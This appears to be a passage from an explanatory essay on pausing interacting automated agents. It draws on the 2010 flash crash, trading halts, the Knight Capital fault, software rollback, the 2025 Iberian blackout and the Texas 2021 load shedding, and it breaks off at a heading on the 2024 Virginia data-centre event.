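# Pausing interacting automated agents in physical infrastructure

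## How pauses and reversals work in markets and software

Pausing a group of automated agents means stopping them from taking new actions, with the intention of letting them resume later. Stock and futures exchanges do this routinely. When prices move too far too fast, an exchange can suspend trading for a few seconds or for the rest of the day, and it can later cancel some of the trades that went through. Pausing agents is more complicated in power grids, road traffic and supply chains, because current, vehicles and goods keep moving after the commands stop.

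AI agents already trade assets. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect them to spread to energy management and transport networks, and suggest drawing lessons from the regulation of financial markets. Financial regulators have dealt with interacting machines for longer than anyone else, but how much of their experience applies to physical infrastructure depends on why trading halts work when they do.

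An agent is a device, program or AI system, such as a thermostat or a trading program, that observes part of a system and acts on it without asking a person each time. Agents interact when the actions of one change what the others observe, and so what they do next. A breaker is a rule that automatically stops activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. It is named after the electrical circuit breaker, a switch that cuts off a current when it grows too strong. A trading halt suspends trading in one security or a whole market, and either a breaker or an official's decision can trigger it. Exchanges use halts to interrupt cascades, which are sequences of failures in which each makes the next more likely.

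### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies' shares, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. It regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen, and no news could explain the pattern, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin recount in *The Flash Crash* (2016). The agents were trading programs that followed fixed or statistical rules, not AI systems of the present kind, but they reacted to one another faster than any person could follow, as present AI agents can.

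The day had begun with worries about Greek government debt, and buyers were already scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the sale in a joint report, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length. The company used a program whose only target was to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

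Under that rule, the program sells faster when trading volume rises, and it doesn't slow down when the price falls. If other programs double their trading, this one doubles its sales a minute later, even when the others are only passing the same contracts back and forth.

Much of the early buying came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much for long. Using the exchange's record of every transaction by account, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of these firms and the other short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts in the four days studied. That was less than a tenth of what the fund company meant to sell, so the contracts had to pass to other buyers. During the crash, the high-frequency programs traded as they had on the three previous days, tending to buy in the seconds when the price rose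 and sell in the seconds when it fell, but the slower market makers changed their behaviour. Meanwhile, arbitrage programs, which profit from price gaps between markets, carried the selling pressure into the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares, along with SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The E-mini had dropped 5% and SPY 6% within four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, under 1% of the number that morning.

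At that second a circuit breaker paused trading in E-mini futures. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had built it to deal with stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. When few buyers are left, one such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. Before executing any orders, the exchange's system checks whether the waiting stop orders would move the E-mini more than 6 index points from its last price. If they would, the system suspends trading in it for five seconds (up to twenty for some other contracts). Traders can still enter, change and withdraw orders during the suspension, but no order executes. An auction of the kind that opens each trading day then sets the price at which trading resumes. Trading restarted at 2:45:33, the price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was close to its level before the fall.

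The pause achieved this without removing the seller. The CFTC and SEC staff report *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) found that the fund company's program kept selling through the recovery until about 2:51. The program still had more than half of its contracts to sell when the pause began. The five-second pause changed the balance of orders by letting buyers add theirs while no seller could use them up. This is only one event, though, and the price might have turned without the pause.

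Researchers also disagree about what set off the fall. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that the cause was spoofing (misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel). The cause matters less for pausing, because the breaker responded to the shortage of buyers and would have done so whatever caused it.

The worst disruption in the stock market came after the pause in the futures market. American shares trade on many venues at once, and in 2010 no circuit breaker could halt trading in an individual stock on all of them. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in its own listed shares when their prices moved sharply, but other venues carried on. Market makers had to quote both a buying and a selling price, and some did so with stub quotes, which SIFMA (2020), the trade association of American securities firms, describes as placeholders as low as a penny or as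 high as $100,000. They never expected anyone to trade at those prices. But once buyers offering realistic prices had withdrawn, automatic sell orders were filled at the placeholder prices. Bids for Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, more than two minutes after the futures pause. Within the same second, Accenture shares traded at both one cent and more than $30.

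Afterwards the exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, under rules that let them void trades that are clearly errors. All but 300 of the cancelled trades happened after 2:45 p.m. The securities included 227 exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares or bonds and trade like a share. The shares in the cancelled trades were worth $212 million at 2:40 p.m. prices.

For an ordinary mistake in one or two stocks, exchanges usually cancel trades 10% to 20% away from the proper price. This time they set the threshold at 60%, so somebody who had sold at 41 cents on the dollar did not get the shares back. Regulators counted about 21,700 trades in exchange-traded funds alone that went through between 2:40 and 3:00 at 10% to 60% below the earlier price. Those trades stood, and they outnumbered the trades the exchanges cancelled in all securities.

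### Five conditions for a useful pause

The futures market came through the afternoon in better order than the stock market did. Comparing the two suggests what a pause needs if it is to do any good:

1. The state of the system stays put while the agents are idle.
2. All the relevant agents stop together.
3. The stop comes in time.
4. People can undo the effects of earlier actions, or compensate for them.
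5. There is an orderly way to restart.

A futures market physically consists of records, so when the exchange stops matching orders, nobody's holdings change and no goods spoil. A suspended market is therefore a safe state, meaning a condition in which a system can stay for the length of a pause without causing harm. This is almost exactly true for a pause of five seconds, but less true over hours, because news arrives, people who need cash cannot sell, and the last price before the halt becomes outdated.

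The exchange could easily stop everyone at once because the E-mini trades on a single platform. One matching engine handles every order, so pausing trading there closed the only channel through which the programs could affect each other. The exchange did not need the programs' cooperation, or to know who owned them or how they worked. They kept running, observing and sending in orders throughout the pause.

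The stock market had no such channel, and the regulators' staff reported disagreement about whether the New York exchange's slowdown had helped. Some people thought it had made things worse by driving impatient orders to venues with even fewer buyers. Others thought it had given buyers time to arrive. The exchange had no cancelled trades, but this is limited evidence that the slowdown helped, because nearly 83% of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade there at all, so the slowdown can't have affected them directly. The staff did not resolve the question.

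The futures breaker acts before a trade executes, so no trade is too fast for it. A human supervisor would have had little hope of reacting within Accenture's seven seconds. Still, the breaker triggered thirteen minutes after the selling began, when prices had already fallen 5%. This late stop was good enough only because prices can recover, so the loss was not yet permanent.

Cancelling trades was possible because a trade in American shares took three business days to settle in 2010. Until then, it was a pair of matching promises, and an exchange could delete both. The delay worked as a buffer, meaning stored stock, energy, fuel, data or time that covers a gap between supply and need. The United States has since shortened this buffer to one day. Cancelling a trade before it settles can still cause problems. If an arbitrageur has bought futures and sold a fund against them, and the exchange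 voids the fund sale, the arbitrageur is left with only the futures, an unintended bet on the market. In the next crash, traders who suspect that officials will cancel their trades also have less reason to buy. The regulators' staff therefore asked for cancellation procedures that investors could predict.

The orderly restart is the easiest condition to overlook. If the exchange had simply resumed matching, the first sell orders could have met the same empty book that had caused the pause. An auction avoids this by gathering buy and sell orders before anything trades. Traders also already knew the procedure, since it opened the market every day, and the circuit breaker had stopped the E-mini several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008.

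### Where halts fall short in finance

After the crash, the SEC banned stub quotes and the exchanges introduced circuit breakers for single shares. A system called limit up-limit down later replaced the first version of these breakers. It forbids trades outside a band around a share's recent price, and if the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that share pauses on every venue. This prevents trading in a share from continuing on one venue while another slows it, as was possible before. However, each share still pauses independently of the others.

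The weakness of this approach showed on the morning of 24 August 2015. Fears about the Chinese economy had set off a worldwide fall in share prices, and American markets opened sharply lower. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts in 327 exchange-traded products. That is almost four halts per product, so a typical restart that morning ended in another halt. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate, cited by an SEC commissioner, that such funds accounted for about 85% of the day's halts.

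Funds suffered most because of how they are priced. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They can do this only if they know what the shares are worth and can trade them. With some shares paused and others late to open, the firms couldn't work out a fair price or protect themselves against a wrong one, so it made sense for them to hold off trading. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, told an advisory committee that some funds then traded far below the value of their holdings. Falls of that size triggered the funds' own breakers.

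A preliminary SEC study found that opening procedures and trading rules had made the swings worse. It also pointed to market orders, which execute at whatever price is available. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* singles out the rules of the exchange that lists most of the funds. The halts were therefore far from the only cause, but each one removed a price that programs elsewhere needed. A pause that looked prudent for one share left the agents that were still trading with less information.

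The United States also has a circuit breaker that stops all share trading at once. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading for fifteen minutes, a 13% fall does so again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Anyone can look up these limits beforehand. Newsquawk's *US Equity Market Circuit Breakers*, an April 2025 notice for traders, converts them into E-mini futures prices. From a reference level of 5,110.25, the first halt would come at 4,755.25.

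Publishing the price limit that triggers a halt can make the halt more likely. A trader who sees the price nearing the limit and fears being unable to sell for fifteen minutes has a reason to sell now. If enough traders sell for this reason, they trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. The five-second pause of 2010 left little room for it because the trigger depended on stop-loss orders that other traders could not see.

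In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker with two limits close together. A 5% fall in the main share index halted trading for fifteen minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, and again on 7 January, the index fell 5%, trading stopped, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of reopening. The authorities dropped the rule after four days of trading. These facts fit well with both a rush to sell before the market closed and a reaction to bad news, since investors were already worried about China's currency and economy. Two days are too few to tell the explanations apart.

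American experience fits the magnet story less well. The market-wide breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, and the SEC asked the exchanges to study the episode, which led to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021). All four halts came at the 7% limit. The market did not fall as far as the 13% limit on any of those days, so traders did not rush to sell after the first halt as they had in China. The wider spacing between limits may have helped. It is harder to establish whether people hurried to sell just before the 7% mark, because that would require a comparison with equally steep falls where no halt was expected, and there are very few of those. I think the evidence suggests that a rush is a real risk where limits are close together, but is unproven elsewhere.

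All of these halts respond to price, but a fault at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 did most of its damage through the quantity of shares traded. Knight was a brokerage that accounted for about 10% of trading in American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC's settlement order, describes what happened. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, and a technician missed one of them. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The function had originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting elsewhere in the program and never retested what was left. When customers' orders reached the eighth server that morning, it therefore sent out orders to fill them again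 and again. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight took 45 minutes to stop the router because it had no procedure for halting it. Unexplained holdings accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could block orders. The main monitoring tool issued no alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching it had to remember them. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails naming the faulty function, but no one acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

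The exchanges' safeguards caught a little of this. In *SEC* (2012), the law firm CMS relayed a statement by Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, that the new single-stock circuit breakers had halted some stocks and that clear rules had determined which trades the exchanges could cancel. The SEC counted only 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight did more than half of the trading. In many of the others, Knight was buying and selling huge amounts at fairly normal prices, which a price limit doesn't prevent. The TRADE reported that the New York exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six.

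The rest of the trades stood. Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others, and it could only get out by trading back. Like a refund or a return shipment, trading back is a compensating action, a new action meant to offset one that cannot be undone. Knight Capital Group (2012) announced the next day that it had closed the position at a loss of about $440 million; the SEC later put the loss above $460 million. The exchanges' decision can be defended because the people on the other side of those 4 million trades had bought and sold in good faith at prices close to normal, and cancelling would have moved Knight's loss onto them.

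### Breakers and rollback in software

Software also has breakers and reversals. A software breaker sits between two programs, one of which repeatedly requests data or a service from the other, and counts the requests that fail. When failures pass a set number, it blocks further requests for a while so that repeated attempts do not overload a service that is already failing. It then lets a trial request through and restores the connection if that succeeds. Researchers and lawmakers now propose breakers for AI agents too. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier recorded state. A database writes each change to a log before making it final, so if a transfer between two accounts fails halfway, it can use the log to restore both balances. Operators can also reinstall the previous version of a program. Knight's technicians tried this and failed, because the earlier version was safe only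 in combination with signals that the rest of the system no longer sent. Rollback can reverse only what the system has recorded and controls. Other effects can only be offset by compensating actions, since restoring a bank's database, for example, does not retrieve cash that a customer has already taken from a machine.

### Stopping commands and stopping a process

A little notation makes it easier to see what changes outside the world of records. Let *x* stand for the state of a system, meaning all the quantities that determine what it does next, such as positions, speeds, temperatures or stocks of goods. Let *u* stand for the agents' action. The state then changes over time according to some rule *f*:

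*dx/dt = f(x, u)*

A pause sets *u* to zero, leaving *dx/dt = f(x, 0)*, which need not be zero. In a suspended futures market it is very nearly zero, because no orders execute and holdings stay as they are. In symbols, the condition that the state stays put is *f(x, 0) ≈ 0*. Markets meet this condition because exchanges built them out of records, and a system built out of physical components has to meet it some other way.

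Take a car on a straight road, ignoring friction. Its state has two parts, position *p* and speed *v*, and the agent's action *u* is acceleration:

*dp/dt = v*,  *dv/dt = u*

When *u* is zero, the car keeps moving at a constant speed. At 20 metres per second, it travels 100 metres during a pause as long as the one in the futures market. To stop the car, the agent has to brake, which at 5 metres per second squared takes four more seconds of commands and 40 metres of road. Cutting off the agent before then would prevent the car from reaching a safe state. Even a stationary car may be unsafe, since it could be on a level crossing.

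In real equipment, *u* may not be zero when the controller stops sending commands. A valve that last received the command "open" usually stays open. If *u₀* is the last command before the pause, the system follows *f(x, u₀)* until it receives another, so a badly timed pause can keep a bad command in effect. Engineers therefore have to decide before the pause what a device will do when it stops receiving commands.

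If a process cannot stop, a buffer can make pausing its agents harmless for a time. Suppose agents normally reorder fuel for a generator that burns *d* litres an hour, and the tank holds *B* litres when the agents are paused. With no deliveries on the way, the tank runs dry after *B/d* hours. If the tank holds 600 litres and the generator burns 50 litres an hour, the pause can last twelve hours minus the time a delivery takes to arrive once the agents start ordering again.

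## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to find the causes. The resulting *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over twenty years and the first caused by excessively high voltage.

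The agents involved were simple automatic devices, not AI agents like those researchers now test on simulated grids. Most were protective relays, which measure voltage, current or frequency at one point and open an electrical circuit breaker when the reading crosses a limit. Engineers say that equipment disconnected this way has tripped. Others were the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid. These devices sent each other no messages, but each changed the voltage that its neighbours measured, much as the trading programs of 2010 affected one another through prices.

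A pause in a market leaves holdings as they were, but when a power plant stops, the grid immediately loses the plant's electricity and its influence on voltage. On 28 April, the effect on voltage made the failure spread.

### Why voltage rises when a plant disconnects

A grid carries two kinds of power. Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), runs motors and lights. Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), moves back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around lines, motors and transformers, and does no net work. Operators watch it because it largely determines voltage. If the equipment in an area produces more reactive power than it absorbs, the voltage there rises.

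A power line can do either. For one phase of a line, the net reactive power it produces is roughly

*Q = ωCV² − ωLI²*

where *V* is the voltage, *I* the current, *C* and *L* the line's capacitance and inductance, and *ω* the grid's frequency multiplied by 2π. A busy line absorbs reactive power and a nearly idle one produces it. Halving the current cuts the absorption to a quarter, and if the voltage then rises, production rises too.

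A solar plant far from its customers can therefore hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power and by keeping the lines loaded with the electricity it sends out. Both effects end immediately if the plant trips.

Three kinds of equipment were supposed to control the voltage in Spain. Nuclear, gas, coal and large hydroelectric plants had to adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed. Solar and wind plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Control-room staff also manually connected and disconnected shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

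### The half hour before the collapse

That morning, Spain had fewer scheduled plants able to control voltage than on any other day recorded in 2025, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). EPRI is an American research institute, and the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for its review. One generator had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. Shortly after 10:30, voltage in part of the main 400-kilovolt (kV) network came close to Spain's upper limit of 435 kV, according to Modern Power Systems, which cites the panel's earlier factual account.

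At 12:03 the grid began to oscillate, with power, voltage and frequency rising and falling about once every 1.6 seconds for nearly five minutes. The panel traced the swings to unstable power converters in southern Spain. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, pointed to one solar plant in the province of Badajoz in its report *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). A slower oscillation followed at 12:19, in which the generators of Spain and Portugal swung against those in the rest of Europe. Rouco's *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (2026) reports that the power crossing the French border varied by 1,480 MW from peak to trough.

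Operators responded with measures they had agreed in advance. They brought extra lines into service, reduced exports to France and Portugal, and set the direct-current link to France to send a constant 1,000 MW. The oscillations had pulled the voltage down to 375 kV in places, so Red Eléctrica also disconnected some shunt reactors.

The oscillations died away, but each of these steps tended to raise the voltage. The same electricity now flowed over more lines, and less of it flowed north, so the lines absorbed less reactive power. From 12:22 the staff began switching reactors back in, and by 12:32 they had connected about 58% of the reactors' total capacity. They had also asked a gas plant in Andalusia to start up, but that would take an hour and a half.

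### From the first trips to the blackout

The voltage was below 420 kV at 12:32:00. Over the next 57 seconds, large solar and wind plants cut their output by about 500 MW, partly to follow their market schedules. Red Eléctrica noted that inverters can make such changes within seconds when prices move. Because the plants ran at a fixed power factor, they also absorbed less reactive power. Another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units reduced output or disconnected. Demand on the local distribution grids appeared to grow by 317 MW, probably in part because rooftop solar systems had tripped.

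The rest took about half a minute. The timings and sizes below come from ENTSO-E, Red Eléctrica, Modern Power Systems and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the panel's findings.

| Time | Event | Size or reading |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer serving solar and wind plants trips in Granada | 355 MW; 417.9 kV on the main network |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations trip in Badajoz | 727 MW |
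| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 MW; voltage passes 435 kV |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding begins | About 3,800 MW flowing in from France |
| 12:33:20.5 | The link to Morocco trips | 314 MW of imports lost |
| 12:33:21.5 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | 48.46 Hz |
| 12:33:24.0 | The direct-current link to France trips | 1,000 MW of exports until then |
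| 12:33:27.3 | The main network is dead | Below 1 kV |

The Granada trip shows the mechanism on a small scale. The plants behind the transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar. When they disconnected, the voltage at that point of the main network rose from just under 418 kV to 424 kV. Voltage also rose elsewhere, bringing other relays closer to their limits. The next trip came nineteen seconds later. About one second after that, several plants disconnected within 650 milliseconds. By 12:33:18 the grid had lost more than 2.5 gigawatts (GW) of generation.

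Until then, the rest of Europe had been covering the shortfall. All generators on a connected alternating-current grid turn in step, and power flows between two regions when the rotors in one lag slightly behind those in the other. A larger lag carries more power up to a limit, beyond which the lines can no longer pull the two regions back into step. Imports from France jumped as Spain lost generation, and the lag passed that limit.

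Relays on the border then disconnected the lines to France, and this stop worked. France lost only about 7 MW of consumption, although one of its nuclear plants tripped, and the rest of the European grid kept running. The relays could protect France because the grid on the French side could still supply itself.

Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds, according to *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces the panel's grading of the incident. The European incident scale counts an overvoltage only if it lasts longer than 30 seconds, so the one that brought down the grid was not counted as a voltage violation.

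### Protection that suits one plant and harms the grid

An overvoltage relay protects a plant's equipment from damage, so to the plant's owner, disconnecting is the cautious choice. But it takes the plant off the grid just when the grid most needs it to absorb reactive power. The other plants can usually make up for one trip, but if many have similar voltage limits, each trip pushes the remaining plants closer to theirs.

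In this respect the relay is more like a stop-loss order than the five-second pause of 2010. The Chicago exchange could hold back all its waiting stop orders at once, but nobody could do the same with the relays because they belonged to many owners. Holding back a relay also leaves the equipment it protects exposed to the high voltage.

Rules can reduce the danger by requiring plants to stay connected to the grid during a brief disturbance, which is called ride-through. In Spain, newer plants on the main network had to withstand 440 kV for at least an hour and as much as 480 kV briefly. Older plants had to stay connected only up to 435 kV. Spanish rules also allowed the grid to run at up to 435 kV, while most of Europe kept to 420 kV, so there was little or no gap between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which plants could disconnect.

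Some plants disconnected before the rules allowed them to. The clearest case is Granada, where both the operator and the panel put the main network's voltage at about 418 kV just before the trip. The relay measured the other side of the transformer, where the voltage was higher. Red Eléctrica inferred that the transformer's adjustable winding was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier. The relay may therefore have measured a real overvoltage, but the plant still broke the rule, which applies to the voltage at the grid connection point. In Cáceres, a solar plant's owner reported a voltage below the level that plants there must withstand for an hour.

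Red Eléctrica considered most of the Badajoz trips inappropriate, but they are harder to judge because it had no high-speed measurements from the two substations. In its factual account, the panel gave 435.4 kV for the first of these trips but cautioned that the loss of the plant might already have affected the reading. Red Eléctrica lacked the data to judge several trips in Segovia, Huelva and Badajoz. Modern Power Systems reports that the Spanish government's inquiry concluded that some plants disconnected below the legal thresholds and others above them, to protect their equipment. The plants that disconnected above the thresholds followed the rules, but they also made the cascade worse.

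The parties disagree about how much the early trips mattered. Rouco, an engineer whose analysis Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned, simulated the grid as it stood at 12:30 and found that it could lose only 1,268 MW of generation before the voltage at Carmona, a substation in the south, went out of control. Reversing the operator's switching of lines and reactors over the previous half hour would have raised this margin to 2,964 MW. On this account, the grid should have survived the loss of generation but had become too fragile to do so.

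Endesa and Iberdrola own power plants, while Red Eléctrica was responsible for the grid's voltage, so each side had a reason to stress the other's failures. The panel, led by experts from Austria and Hungary, whose grids were unaffected, found fault with both. Some relays had limits below the legal minimum or acted without the time delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Several large conventional generators met their reactive-power targets less than 75% of the time, and the rules set no financial penalty for missing them. The panel's simulations showed that more spare capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Adding that capacity seems the stronger remedy, because correct relay settings would only have given staff more time to switch the remaining reactors by hand.

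### Load shedding and the speed it needs

When generators fail, a grid's last defence is load shedding, which disconnects some electricity users to keep the rest of the grid running. It has to be automatic because a grid stores very little energy.

The quickest store is the rotation of the generators themselves. If users take more power than the plants produce, the difference comes out of the rotors' energy of motion and they slow down. The grid's frequency falls with them. Let *f₀* be the normal frequency, *S* the total rated power of the generators, and *H* the inertia constant, which is the rotors' stored energy divided by *S* and comes out in seconds. The stored energy at normal speed is then *HS*. Since energy of motion depends on the square of speed, the energy at frequency *f* is *HS(f/f₀)²*. Setting its rate of change equal to *ΔP*, the power produced minus the power used, gives,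 for frequencies near normal,

*df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2HS)*

where *df/dt* is the change in frequency per second.

If an illustrative grid with *f₀* = 50 Hz, *S* = 25 GW and *H* = 3 seconds suddenly loses 2.5 GW of generation, its frequency falls by 50 × 2.5 / (2 × 3 × 25), or about 0.83 Hz per second. It reaches 49 Hz in about 1.2 seconds if nothing else responds. The stored energy is a buffer, like the fuel tank in the previous section, but falling from 50 Hz to 49 Hz releases only about 4% of it. The grid can use only a small part of the buffer because protection systems disconnect generators when the frequency drops too far.

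If relays disconnect users drawing 2 GW in time, the shortfall drops to 0.5 GW and the grid's frequency falls more slowly, at about 0.17 Hz per second. This gives other power plants several seconds to increase their output. A person in a control room couldn't disconnect the first users quickly enough.

Spain's grid on 28 April was close to this example. Rouco estimated demand at about 25 GW and the inertia constant at 2.31 seconds. With these values, if Spain had been isolated and lost 2.5 GW, its frequency would have fallen to 49 Hz in about 0.9 seconds. The connection to the rest of Europe kept the frequency much steadier during the first trips. However, more inertia would not have saved the grid. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with the rest of Europe because plants were disconnecting so fast.

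Load shedding in Spain started with pumps that push water uphill into storage reservoirs, since disconnecting them does not cut power to homes. According to Red Eléctrica, relays cut about 2,000 MW of pumps at 49.5 Hz and another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz. At 49 Hz they began to cut industrial users and local distribution grids. Industrial users on the main network accounted for about 1,400 MW. The panel found that the schemes in both countries worked as designed.

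The automatic load-shedding systems could not stop the collapse, because they responded to low frequency while generators were disconnecting because of high voltage. Red Eléctrica reported that the load shedding raised the voltage further. When users disconnect, the lines carry less power and so absorb less reactive power, and the users also stop absorbing any themselves. The problem then spread to the northern half of the country. The government's inquiry concluded more cautiously that load shedding may have contributed to the overvoltage. The panel included the loss of reactive-power absorption by users in its chain of causes.

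It is therefore fairly certain that load shedding, while supporting the frequency, also raised the voltage and helped disconnect more generators, which partly undid its benefit. The size of this effect is uncertain because generators and users were disconnecting in the same few seconds, and local grid operators supplied little data on when their users were disconnected.

The direct-current link to France also made matters worse, because it kept following its last command, to export 1,000 MW, after the other lines to France had disconnected. This is a real example of the problem of a constant *u₀* from the previous section. Given Rouco's figure for the energy stored in Spain's rotors, 1,000 MW of extra demand speeds up the fall in frequency by about 0.4 Hz per second. The true effect was smaller because Portugal's generators shared the load. Red Eléctrica said that its French counterpart had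 declined to include frequency control when the two companies designed the link.

### Texas in February 2021

Load shedding succeeded in Texas four years earlier, under very different conditions. During a severe winter storm, the cold shut down power plants and gas wells while people needed more heating. In the early hours of 15 February 2021, ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, ordered local electricity companies to disconnect users. People gave these orders and had minutes to do so, because the generators failed one after another over hours.

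Texas still came close to losing more generators. The joint 2021 report by the energy regulator FERC and the reliability organisation NERC found that the grid's frequency, normally 60 Hz, stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes, relays would have started disconnecting them. The frequency recovered after ERCOT had ordered cuts in demand of about 10,500 MW. The cuts peaked at 20,000 MW. Frequency was the right quantity to act on because Texas was short of generation and high voltage was not causing its plants to disconnect.

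But many of the state's power plants burned gas, and the equipment that produces and moves gas often runs on electricity. Many gas suppliers had not registered their sites as critical, so the electricity companies cut them off along with other customers. This left some power plants with less fuel, which prolonged the shortage. The investigators found that frozen equipment caused more of the gas loss than the power cuts did, and gas production had begun to fall before the cuts started.

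The outages lasted for days in some homes, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. The grid could tolerate the cuts for as long as necessary, but an unheated house was safe for only a few hours. Load shedding saved Texas from a complete collapse that could have lasted for weeks, but the operators needed to know which users the power plants depended on.

### Restarting a dead grid

The Chicago exchange restarted E-mini trading after five seconds. Spain's grid took about 30 seconds to collapse after the Granada trip and more than 15 hours to recover fully.

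Most power plants need outside electricity to start, for their pumps, fans and controls. Starting without it is called a black start, and hydroelectric plants did this in Spain and Portugal. Restoration began at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, according to Balkan Green Energy News. Operators use such a plant to energise a few lines, then connect users in small blocks because each block disturbs the frequency of the still tiny grid. Voltage is a problem again, since a long line with few users produces reactive power. Once several of these small grids are stable, operators synchronise and join them.

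According to Power Magazine, many of the electrical islands that operators tried to start in Spain collapsed or never got going, including those in Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia. Operators had to re-energise the affected regions from their neighbours. Some black-start units were difficult to start, and voice communication failed at power plants and local grid companies. Solar systems that operators could neither see nor control also destabilised the islands by feeding in power. Operators could not hold back small solar systems the way an exchange can make every trader wait for an auction before the market reopens.

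The border relays also helped with the recovery, because they had disconnected Spain from France and Morocco early enough to keep those countries' grids running, and both could then send power into Spain. Half of the demand was restored by 10 p.m., according to Energymagz. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4 a.m.

### Changes since the blackout

Most of the panel's remedies aim to keep plants connected and make them respond to voltage, and few involve pausing anything. The panel wants solar and wind plants to control voltage wherever they can, and grid operators to switch shunt reactors automatically. It also recommends limiting Spain's main network to 420 kV, which would restore a margin below the relays' limits. It wants operators to check that those limits are correct, and even small solar systems to stay connected through short periods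 of high voltage. Large electricity users can also disconnect together, as data centres in Virginia did in July 2024.

There is some evidence that automatic switching works. EPRI describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, which is very long for a grid. Thirty-five devices that produce or absorb reactive power switched themselves in or out in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. These were also simple interacting agents, but engineers had designed them to act together. EPRI warns that a badly designed scheme could itself cause abnormal voltages.

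The panel recommends load-shedding schemes that detect fast voltage changes and avoid cutting off a neighbourhood when its solar panels are supplying more power than it uses. It also recommends realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup communication that does not rely on public telephone networks.

Spain has adopted part of this. On 12 June 2025, before the panel had finished its work, the country changed its voltage-control procedure to let renewable plants take part. The law had not allowed this before, according to an industry statement published by Strategic Energy. Red Eléctrica began what it calls reinforced operation the day after the blackout, and this was still in force in April 2026, according to Enginyers Industrials de Catalunya's *Informe final sobre l’apagada del 28 abril 2025 12.33 h* (2026). Rouco found that the minimum number of gas plants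 running in Andalusia had changed markedly since the blackout. In his simulation, the five that ran there on 30 April would have more than doubled the margin at Carmona, to 2,758 MW. The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and its mandate does not include monitoring whether anyone follows them.

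## Data centres that left the Virginia grid together in July 2024

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a fault on a single power line in Northern Virginia led data centres to stop drawing about 1,500 MW from the grid. The grid's operators had neither ordered nor expected this, and for a few minutes the grid had too much power. Spain's grid collapsed nine months later after power plants, rather than electricity users, disconnected.

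The agents were the automatic controls of the data centres' backup power systems. These controls are simple devices that follow fixed rules, even where the computers they protect run AI.

### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

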